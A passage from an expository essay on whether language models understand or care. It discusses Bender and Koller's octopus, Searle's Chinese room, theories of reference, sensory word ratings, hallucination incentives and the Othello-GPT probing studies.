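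This shows that the numbers don't represent stakes, so if a robot has any, they have to come from something else. It doesn't prove that the robot has none. Economists represent people's preferences with utility numbers that we can shift and rescale in the same way, and people certainly have things at stake.

Training gives another reason for caution about saying that a program has something at stake. Reward changes the program's weights so that some actions become more likely, and this can happen without the program wanting reward. Alex Turner argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that a trained system need not be pursuing reward at all. Developers usually switch the reward off after training, and the system goes on acting as before. If reward was what the system had at stake, losing it made no difference to its behaviour.

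A goal that training has built into the system is a more promising candidate. An agent that keeps working round obstacles to finish a task has something like a concern with finishing it, at least in Dennett's sense that we can predict what it will do by treating it as having that goal. This would still not be enough for Shakeri, who ends with the slogan "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care." That comes close to the enactivists' demand for precariousness. But rotting can't be sufficient either, since a bacterium can rot, and for Lemelin it is the wrong kind of vulnerability. On his reading of Heidegger, the death that matters is the collapse of a person's way of making sense of things, not the end of her metabolism. So Shakeri and Lemelin, both Heideggerians, agree that machines don't care, but their reasons would lead to different verdicts on a machine that had to keep itself alive.

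### Does "it does not care" predict any failure?

Shakeri accepts the engineering successes and asks what a machine is doing when it performs a task. But he also says that the lack of care is "genuinely explanatory", and he gives examples. A triage program that minimises costs denies treatment to expensive patients. A policing program that maximises arrests sends officers back to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. A recommendation program that maximises engagement learns to promote outrage. Engineers would say that somebody chose the wrong objective in each case. Shakeri thinks this is true but incomplete, because the program also couldn't question whether it should optimise the objective at all.

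None of the three programs could ask whether it should pursue its objective, because none had any way to represent an objection to it. A calculator can't ask whether it should be adding either, and nobody needs the concept of care to explain why. A chatbot can represent an objection, and if asked to design the triage program, it will often point out that denying treatment to expensive patients is wrong. Shakeri can reply that training produced the objection, so it is only more optimisation. That may be so, but then a system can object and still lack care, so the three programs' inability to object doesn't show that they lacked it.

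His example from image generation has the same problem. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli (2024) showed that some diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, produce new pictures by combining small patches of their training images. Each patch fits its neighbours, but the whole can go wrong, which explains why such models sometimes draw trousers with three legs. Shakeri takes the third leg as a sign that the model has no world in which trousers are for wearing. Kamb and Ganguli attribute it to inductive bias. The networks they analysed process only small regions of an image, so they have no mechanism for keeping the number of legs right. This explanation predicts when the error will occur and how to reduce it, for instance by letting distant parts of the image influence each other. Shakeri's explanation doesn't predict the error, because a model that doesn't care about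 trousers could just as well draw two legs.

Shakeri half accepts this. He says he is diagnosing what kind of thing is prone to such failures, not offering a causal alternative to the statistical explanations. A diagnosis can be worth having without naming a rival cause, but if it doesn't change what we should expect the system to do, the system's failures can't support it. The same question arises when Lemelin cites a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and treats the case as an expression of the models' indifference. A system that cared about nobody could still have had reliable safeguards, and people who care deeply sometimes say terrible things to those in distress.

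In one case, a system's lack of care might predict something that its objective alone doesn't. Shakeri describes a manager who introduces an automatic scheduling system for her staff, optimises it correctly, and feels that something is badly wrong. He admits that people often ignore such feelings, and claims only that they can have them and machines can't. If the feeling ever affects what people do, managers should sometimes stop a project that is going well by every measure they were given, and systems without care should do so less often. Researchers could test this by giving people and AI agents the same long task, letting it become harmful in a way that no instruction mentions, and counting how many of each stop without being told to. If the agents stopped as often as the people, Shakeri could still maintain that they had stopped without caring, but he could no longer point to anything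 they failed to do.

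## An octopus that reads messages: can understanding come from text alone?

Haugeland asked what a reader has to bring to a text. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) consider a reader that has nothing but text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means, and they illustrate this with a story about an octopus.

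A and B, who both speak English, are each alone on a separate island. They use telegraphs left by earlier visitors to send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

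This may work for small talk. But then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often sent that when A wrote about similar things, and A may well be satisfied. Finally an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

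The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning relates the form of an expression (marks, sounds or bytes) to something outside language.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text has access only to form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for anyone to learn the relation.

For premise 1, Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding e means working out i from it. "Open the window!" is about a window, and someone who has only seen the word "window" alongside other words has no way to connect it to an actual window.

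Bender and Koller support premise 3, the controversial one, with two simpler cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever being shown a program running, and is then asked to run one. In the second, a model is trained on English text and a collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, and say this illustrates their point, because the training data lack what the tests require.

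They also concede that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. A learner that could recognise these tests would have some access to what programs do. This seems to matter more than they allow, because ordinary writing also contains many records of what happened when people acted on other text. In the comments under a recipe, for example, people report that the cake sank. A reader still has to work out that these are records.

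Bender and Koller doubt that the octopus could keep replying sensibly without learning meaning, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But the octopus might find general procedures instead of memorising, as a system can when it learns to add.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers who responded thought text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language.

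### What the octopus adds to the Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the older and more famous thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, identifying them only by their shape. The symbols coming in include stories and questions about them, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. His immediate target was Schank's restaurant program.

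Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". His reply isn't decisive, because a man who had memorised billions of rules might be running a process that understood things he didn't, just as he digests food without knowing how digestion works. But critics still have to explain what in the process would do the understanding.

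Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect, so no improvement in chatbots could refute him. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expect the octopus to fail when the bear arrives, and evidence can count against that. The octopus also has to find its own rules from messages it can't interpret, whereas someone who knew Chinese could have written Searle's rule book.

Searle and Bender and Koller also disagree about whether access to the world would help. When critics suggested putting the room inside a robot with a camera, Searle answered that the camera would only send him more symbols. Bender and Koller accept that photographs or interaction could supply some of what is missing. Searle's answer seems too strong, since the optic nerve also delivers only electrical pulses to the brain. He would say that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but then his argument depends on those powers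 and the room only illustrates it.

### Can a word borrow its reference?

Some philosophers think Bender and Koller make it too hard for a word to refer to something. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin by comparing two appearances of the same sentence. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that result.

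Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one false sentence. The only thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel, yet he can still talk about Peano. *Externalists* about reference, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, explain this by the name's history. Luke picked up the name from people who had it from others, and the chain goes back to Peano. Similarly, Putnam said that he could talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, because other people could tell them apart.

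The text used to train a language model also has this kind of history. So Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's words might refer to Peano or to coconuts even if it has no way to recognise either. That depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community in the right way, which they leave open.

This is a good answer to the claim that nothing trained on strings could produce words that refer. But it makes reference so easy to achieve that reference is no longer much evidence of understanding. Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. Similarly, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the octopus doesn't understand enough to help A with the catapult.

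Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model cannot have even this much reference. In their view, words get a definite meaning on a particular occasion only through a speaker's intentions, which may be implicit, and language models lack the right kind. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes that she means that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant. Borrowing a name also takes an intention to use it for whatever other speakers use it for. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor.

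Their argument about intentions is stronger than their argument about models. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true of the initial vector in a transformer, but attention then mixes in the surrounding words, so the later vectors for "bat" differ between the two texts. They also point out that models split text into pieces that often aren't units of meaning, but people can read letters, which aren't units of meaning either. These two features therefore don't rule out intentions in models, though this doesn't show that models have them.

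In a better argument, they imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as we do but means something wildly different by them. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so meaning seems to make no difference to the model. The case is harder to construct than it sounds, because if "bat" and "soup" swapped meanings tomorrow, people would start writing that they had bat for lunch, and the text would change. To keep the text the same, we would have to reinterpret nearly every word at once. Putnam showed in 1981 that this is always possible in principle, but he was writing about human languages, so for people too, something other than the pattern of sentences has to fix what they mean.

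In "Turing's Test" (1990), Donald Davidson argued that a typed conversation can't show whether a machine means anything, because it hides how the machine's words are connected with things. On his account, a speaker's simplest words get their content from what regularly causes her to use them. He later added that this requires at least two creatures who respond to the same object and to each other. Otherwise, nothing would settle whether a child's "cup" is about the cup or about the light reaching her eye.

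Davidson could accept the story about Luke, who learned plenty of words in the presence of apples, tables and other people before he borrowed "Peano", but the octopus has borrowed every word it uses. Mandelkern and Linzen offer Izzy as a counterexample. He has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it fluently and one day sends "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer to things. But Izzy has a human brain and body, and presumably wants to get out. It is hard to know how much of the intuition would remain without these.

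Davidson's requirement has problems too. It implies that his own lightning-made replica means nothing by its first words. Davidson accepted this, but many people find it unbelievable. The requirement also leaves open how direct the contact has to be. Cups do cause the word "cup" to appear in a model's training text, through the people who wrote it.

Another part of Davidson's work counts against the idea that language models are cut off from our world. M. Beatrice Fazi has suggested that a language model builds a world of its own, unconnected with ours. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, objects by drawing on Davidson's argument that we can't make sense of a conceptual scheme entirely separate from our own. He argues that if a model's sentences mean anything, they concern the same objects and events that ours do. That seems right, but Bender and Koller dispute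 that a model's sentences mean anything.

### Meaning as a place among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", although nobody can point at either. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends very little on what stamps look like. We would still recognise a stamp if it were made of glass, larger than a house or only online, because one pays for it and it gets a letter delivered. On this *conceptual role* view, a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other words, such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Text is a good source of these relations because people's concepts shaped it.

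Piantadosi and Hill still count reference as one optional part of a word's role, so the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means, but not the part about appearance. They compare the octopus to people who talked about water before anyone knew that it was H₂O. The word "water" already had meaning for those people, and chemistry added to it.

The standard worry about conceptual roles is that too many different things can share the same one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this with the word "and". "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. But an electrical gate that outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high follows exactly the same pattern, with voltages in place of truth. So even if a model's "and" fits the pattern, it means "and" only if the things it joins already mean something. A larger web of relations would rule out more of these unintended readings, but perhaps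 not all. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* concludes that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world, such as learning to say "this is a cat" in front of a cat.

To see how much relations can help, suppose the octopus has to match the words "north", "south", "east" and "west" to four directions.

| What the octopus has to go on | Matches that still fit |
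|---|---|
| The four words | 24 |
| Also which words are opposites | 8 |
| Also someone pointing north | 2 |
| Also someone pointing east | 1 |

Bender and Koller are right that text can supply the second row but never the third, because rotating the whole map doesn't change the relations between the words. But the octopus needs to see only two examples, someone pointing north and someone pointing east, to work out south and west as well. So what text leaves out may be essential but quite small.

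Real models show something similar. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the vectors that text-trained models use for colour words with a map of how similar the colours look to people. The two matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave text-trained models a few examples that linked words to positions on a simple grid, or to the numbers that define a colour on a screen. The small models did poorly, but the largest learned the examples and could also apply some words it had been given no examples of, as if it had been taught "left" and could work out "right". Piantadosi and Hill take this to mean that the model already had the right relations between words, which only needed to be linked to the grid or the colours.

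### Words for touch and movement

Colours and directions are favourable cases, since people write about them a lot and they form tidy systems. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues tested a much wider range of words. They asked language models, including versions of GPT and Google's models, to rate 4,442 words on the same scales that people had used in two earlier projects, one with 829 participants and the other with about 3,500. Some scales were not directly about the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through sight, touch, smell and other senses, or how much they use their hands, mouth, legs or other parts of the body when dealing with it.

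The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory scales, less close on the sensory scales and least close on the movement scales. Bender and Koller would expect roughly this pattern, though the difference is one of degree. One simple explanation is that people rarely write down what every reader already knows from having a body. They seldom mention picking up a coffee with their hand, for example, unless something about it was odd. Bender and Koller similarly note that people seldom bother to call a dog four-legged.

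Models that had also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's, mostly on questions connected with vision. The images probably helped, because the models' other differences, such as size, wouldn't obviously improve the vision ratings more than the rest.

A common way to train on images is to give a model pictures with their captions and adjust its weights until each picture's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to other captions' vectors. The captions supply the link between words and pictures that was missing from Bender and Koller's example of unlabelled photographs, and they say their argument doesn't apply to systems with such data. A model trained this way can pick out the coconut, but it may not know how heavy a coconut is to lift. Those who think representation requires a function would also say that matching pictures to captions isn't enough unless training selects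 the match for its connection with real coconuts.

The ratings are also an indirect test of understanding. A model that exactly matched people's ratings of how much they use their hands with a cup might only have learned how people answer surveys. A mismatch also doesn't show that a model fails to understand a word, since people born blind would rate many words differently for vision than sighted people do and still understand them fully.

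### Other people's lives in the text

Phenomenologists explain why text-trained models do so well without assuming that the models understand anything. In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs describe asking GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, a question from a survey about people's experiences during the Covid pandemic. It produced a believable first-person account of growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. Nobody had lived through the experiences in the account, but many people had written about similar ones, often in similar phrases.

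Durt and his co-authors reject Bender and Koller's sharp distinction between form and meaning. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they hold that the meaning of a word can usually be explained by its use in people's activities. Some of this use leaves traces in writing. A model can capture those traces statistically, including the clichés and prejudices they contain, without living through any of the situations that produced them.

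Durt and colleagues' account of speaking explains why the traces are so regular. Someone who starts a sentence usually doesn't know exactly how it will end. Her first words allow some continuations and rule out others, and the next words come to her without a search. Much of what she says rearranges familiar pieces, which Durt and colleagues compare to making a collage. If people speak like this, it is less surprising that a machine can continue their sentences by prediction.

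This is a better explanation than "the model must be conscious", the claim they mainly want to resist. It is a weaker argument against representational understanding. It explains why the patterns are in the text, but a model still has to find them and combine them correctly in cases nobody wrote about. The model might do this by building a representation of the situation, and the origin of the patterns doesn't settle whether it does.

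Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* argues that the word "context" has confused the debate. *Co-text* is the text around a word. *Context* includes the co-text and everything else that affects what the word means, such as who is speaking, what they are doing and what happened yesterday. If a note on the fridge reads "Your turn", a flatmate knows what it means because she remembers who cooked last night. A language model has only the two words, unless someone types in the rest of the context.

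Durt uses the distinction against the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who gives the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard one can learn part of the word's meaning from being told it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning concludes that meaning consists of connections between words and that language models therefore learn meanings. Durt answers that the explanation helps only because the listener already knows what some of the other words are about. Someone who knew only the relations between unknown symbols would be in the same position as the person in the Chinese room.

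This is a fair reply to Manning, whose example starts from someone who already knows a great deal. Durt's stronger claim is that a model only ever has co-text, even when its input is a video file, because the computer turns the video into tokens. This claim has the same problem as Searle's answer about the camera. If encoding a scene turned it into mere text, nerves would do that too, since they also encode what people see. Durt can truthfully reply that people act in the scene and care about it, but then the important difference is acting and caring, not context versus co-text.

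He ends with a more useful question: how far can computing with co-text make up for missing context? The answer will vary from task to task, since a contract is supposed to state everything relevant and a note on a fridge leaves nearly all of it out.

A related tradition, *hermeneutics*, studies interpretation. Hans-Georg Gadamer, a student of Heidegger's, argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that readers always come to a text with expectations from their own time and tradition, which he called their horizon. For Gadamer, understanding an old text means letting its horizon and one's own change each other, and applying the text to one's own situation. For example, a judge deciding whether a ban on "vehicles" in a park covers electric scooters comes to understand the rule better by making the decision, and has to answer for it.

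Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, builds on this tradition. He reserves "understanding" for people with a place in history and treats a model's output as a candidate reading that somebody must accept, revise or reject. He worries that lawyers and teachers will take one fluent reading as settled and forget the others, so he wants systems to display alternative readings and the passages that support them. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on his definition of understanding. We also ask human judges to give reasons and cite the law, even though nobody doubts that they can understand it.

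Krämer (2025), in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, sees the models' lack of understanding as a strength. People have long got results by manipulating signs without thinking about what they mean. A child can do long multiplication correctly without knowing why the method works. Krämer calls chatbots "meaning-blind" in this productive sense. The comparison shows that good results don't prove understanding. But long multiplication was designed by people who understood numbers and could explain why it works. No one designed the procedures inside a language model, so someone has to find out what they are before comparing them with long multiplication.

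### What Aristotle learned from Galileo

Durt and his co-authors use the traces of human life in text to explain why models succeed. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) use them to explain why models hallucinate, that is, make up fluent statements. They argue that a transformer relates words to one another much as hammers are related to nails and houses in Heidegger's account of the world, so its text seems to make sense. But they call the transformer's relations "flat", because nothing in them comes from living in time, having moods or caring about anything. When a question depends on these, they say, the model still answers, but invents something.

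Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a request to explain how learning from Galileo about the motion of the heavens influenced Aristotle's philosophy. The two names occur in similar texts, so a model may produce a fluent explanation, even though Aristotle died nearly nineteen centuries before Galileo was born. The same model often gives the right dates when asked separately when each man lived. They argue that, for people, the order of history rules out such an explanation in advance.

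People have moods, cares and a life in time, but they can still go along with a false assumption if it fits the theme. When Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most answered "two", though they knew that it was Noah. In both cases, the knowledge seems to be available but not retrieved.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also say that a transformer cannot decline to answer, because it must always produce another token. But "I don't know" is made of tokens too, and models can learn to produce it. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a simpler explanation of why they often don't. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer,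 the same guess would average −0.8. If this explanation is right, changing the scoring will change how often models invent things. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current leading models are less likely to fall for the Aristotle question, but they attribute this to filters that leave the underlying flatness unchanged. They expect the errors to return elsewhere, but unless they specify where and how often, almost any result will fit that prediction.

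### Would a chatbot help with the bear now?

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on text, the same plea for help with a bear that the octopus received. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the shop. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never answered eight. They argued that such sums were beyond any pure language model.

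That prediction failed within the year. The paper that introduced GPT-3, also from 2020, reported that the model, trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers correctly 100 per cent of the time after seeing worked examples in its prompt. Chatbots in 2026 do much harder arithmetic, usually give sensible advice about bears, and can count the dogs in a photograph. They still make things up, and the word ratings suggest that learning from text leaves the largest gaps in the kind of knowledge people get from moving and handling things.

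The successes of 2026 don't cleanly test whether text is enough, though, because most leading models now also learn from images, and developers reward them for solving problems. GPT-3 had neither advantage, so its sums are better evidence. But in arithmetic, the relations between the symbols are nearly all there is to know, so Bender and Koller can still argue that understanding the word "coconut" takes more.

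They can also point out that the octopus overheard only two people, neither of whom ever mentioned a bear, while a modern model has read advice from thousands of people who have met one. But they said that the amount of text made no difference to their argument. More text evidently makes a great difference to what a text-trained system can do, including in some of the cases they chose. It is harder to tell from the system's replies whether more text also changes what happens inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports Pavlick's view that researchers should settle this by studying the models' internal representations, since thought experiments alone can't.

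## A network trained on Othello moves: does it represent the board?

Board games make it easier to check whether a network's internal states represent the situation it is dealing with, because the whole position can be written down for comparison. Nobody can do this for the situations a chatbot writes about. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its internal states. The network was in much the same position as the octopus, except that the researchers could look inside it.

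In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs on them, but a disc's colour may have changed several times since it was placed, and the legal moves depend on the colours.

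Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares a code number and generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. The network's only task was to predict the next number in a game. It never received a board, the rules, or any sign that C4 is next to B4. Because the moves were random, the network could learn which moves were legal but nothing about good play. On games outside the training data, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for the same network before training.

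Memorised games can't explain how the network predicts legal moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network after leaving out every game that starts with one of them, a quarter of all possible games. On games this copy had never seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

### How a probe reads a square

Othello-GPT, as the researchers called the network, has eight layers. After each move, every layer produces a list of 512 numbers that depends on the game so far. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given property out of a network's internal activity, in this case the state of one square. It works like this:

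1. The researchers run the network on many games and save the 512 numbers from one layer after each move.
2. An ordinary Othello program replays the same games and records whether the square was empty, black or white each time.
3. Training adjusts the probe until it predicts these records from the 512 numbers. The network's own weights stay as they are.
4. The researchers test the probe on examples they kept out of its training.

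A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the highest sum. A *nonlinear* probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Li and colleagues trained both kinds on the trained network and on an untrained one with random weights. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
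|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Probes do better than that even on the untrained network, because random weights still preserve some information about which squares the players have used. The right baseline is therefore the untrained network, and the nonlinear result is impressive compared with it. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* raises a general doubt about nonlinear probes. The network might store the moves in some convenient form, and the probe might then compute the board from them.

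### Changing the board inside the network

Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about the board, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, chose one square and adjusted the 512 activations by gradient descent until the probe gave a different colour for that square. This works like a training step, except that the activations change and the weights stay fixed. They repeated the change in the later layers, because those layers also draw on unaltered information and can restore the old colour.

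They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. If that position had eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted as errors the legal moves it had missed and the illegal ones it had included. In 1,000 cases the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unaltered predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered position, so it couldn't have occurred in training. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the unaltered predictions.

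*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) repeats a comparison that Kenneth Li, the Othello study's first author, has used to explain this. Two friends play Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which can't see the board, starts calling out legal moves too. On its perch, the friends find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches their game. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

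The edit also shows that the internal board can be wrong and still guide behaviour, which a representation must be able to do. After the edit, the internal board no longer matches the game so far, and the network predicts moves that would be legal on that board. But the comparison with the crow makes the 2022 result look slightly stronger than it is, because anyone could see the seeds, whereas Li and colleagues could find the board only with a nonlinear probe.

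### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the first probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. They instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with about 75 per cent when discs were labelled black or white.

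A row of three squares shows why the labels matter. Square A is empty, B has a white disc and C has a black one.

| Case | Black-and-white code | Mine-and-theirs code | Does a move to A capture B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to move | empty, white, black | empty, theirs, mine | yes |
| White to move | empty, white, black | empty, mine, theirs | no |
| Black to move, after editing B | empty, black, black | empty, mine, mine | no |

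The first two rows have the same black-and-white code but different answers, so a network using that code would also have to check whose turn it is. In the other code, "empty, theirs, mine" means A is legal whichever player is about to move.

The example also shows why linear probes for black and white failed. Let r be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when r × t is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe computes a score of the form ar + bt + c, so it can't multiply r by t. The scores for the two black cases (r and t both +1 or both −1) add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases. Putting both black cases above zero and both white cases below it would require 2c to be both positive and negative, so no choice of a, b and c works.

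About 53 per cent of the squares were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to the linear probes' accuracy. The doubt about nonlinear probes was partly justified, because they seem to have been doing the multiplication. But the network had already tracked the flips, which was harder.

The edit in the last row of the table switches the disc on B from "theirs" to "mine". Suppose the network stores B as −2 on a scale where negative numbers mean "theirs" and positive ones mean "mine". Adding 4 makes it +2, so the three squares become "empty, mine, mine", and the network should stop predicting a move to A unless another line makes it legal. In the real network, the scale is a direction in the space of the 512 numbers, and Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of that direction in each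 layer. After they switched a disc's owner this way, the network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by pushing its square towards "empty", the average was 0.02.

They take this partly as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Someone watching a game would naturally label the discs black and white, but "mine" and "theirs" suits a system that has to find the next legal move. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong categories.

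### Later checks

High probe accuracy isn't very impressive if most of the board is easy to predict without following the captures. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore calculates a baseline, which is how well one could predict each square from the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The gap between that baseline and a perfect score is the headroom, which only a system that tracks flips can recover. If the baseline were 80 per cent, a probe with 95 per cent accuracy would recover three quarters of the headroom. In the re-test, a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99 per cent accuracy and recovered 92 per cent of the headroom. That is probably an underestimate, because the new probes had less training data than the original ones.

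Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the result depended on one kind of network. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The models' internal features were also so similar that the researchers could match them across models with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without examples of which features corresponded. These results make it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of one network, though models can also develop similar features because they have all learned the same shortcuts.

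Using 64 separate probes also doesn't show whether the network represents "mine at B4" and "mine at C4" in related ways. A person applies one idea of "my disc" to every square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and reports shared structure across the probes' directions, so the network seems to represent the board as more than 64 unrelated facts.

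### A board computed by rules of thumb

A person given a list of moves would replay them one at a time, updating the board after each. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers to carry out steps in sequence. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board is available only in a later layer than the ones that would use it.

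*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) suggests that the network instead adds up many local rules of thumb. For example, one neuron in the second layer becomes active when A4 was the last move and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards the label "theirs", since the player who has just moved is now the opponent. This is right if the move to A4 captured discs along that line. If the capture was in another direction, the neuron may push them towards the wrong label, and later layers usually correct the mistake. The rule applies only to those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs its own rule.

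Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal, such as "empty, theirs, mine" along a particular diagonal. According to the report, the whole board has 1,036 such patterns, and some neurons detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree that uses at most four yes-or-no questions about any position. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the layer they call layer 5. They then switched off the neurons that detected one pattern and measured the change in the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal. Excluding squares near the centre, that probability fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where the pattern made the move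 legal, compared with 0.76 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but in most positions the move kept some of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms.

The rules may also be more orderly than the word "bag" suggests. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which began as a bachelor's thesis, describes them as a family of rules that each check for a run of "mine" discs, of a specific length and in a specific direction, ending at a "yours" disc.

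### Is a collection of rules a representation?

Some of the rules work out the colours of the discs, and these rules can be wrong. Others find the legal moves. Calling these "rules of thumb" is slightly misleading, because a move to an empty square is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, so a complete list of the 1,036 patterns would never give a wrong answer. This also explains the success with positions that no game could reach. They still consist of ordinary lines of discs, so a network could get them right by checking patterns, without representing captures in general.

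That weakens the case that Othello-GPT has learned the rules of Othello as a person would. Someone who knows how captures work can play on a ten-by-ten board straight away, but a rule tied to A4, B4 and C4 doesn't apply to a square that was never in the training data.

It weakens the case for the board much less. Li and colleagues set out to test the sceptical view that such networks learn only surface statistics, a long list of correlations that doesn't reflect the process behind the data. Changing one square in the middle of Othello-GPT's computation adjusts all the moves that depend on that square, which wouldn't happen if the network had a separate shortcut from past moves to each legal move. The early rules contribute to a shared record of the position, and the later rules use it. These are rules about a board, and together they produce a record of it even though they don't form a single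 neat procedure.

Othello-GPT has a good part of a world model. There is strong evidence that it represents the state of the board, but the evidence that it has learned the rules is mixed. The inductive bias probe, which tests what a network carries over to new tasks, has raised further doubts about how much of the game such networks have learned.

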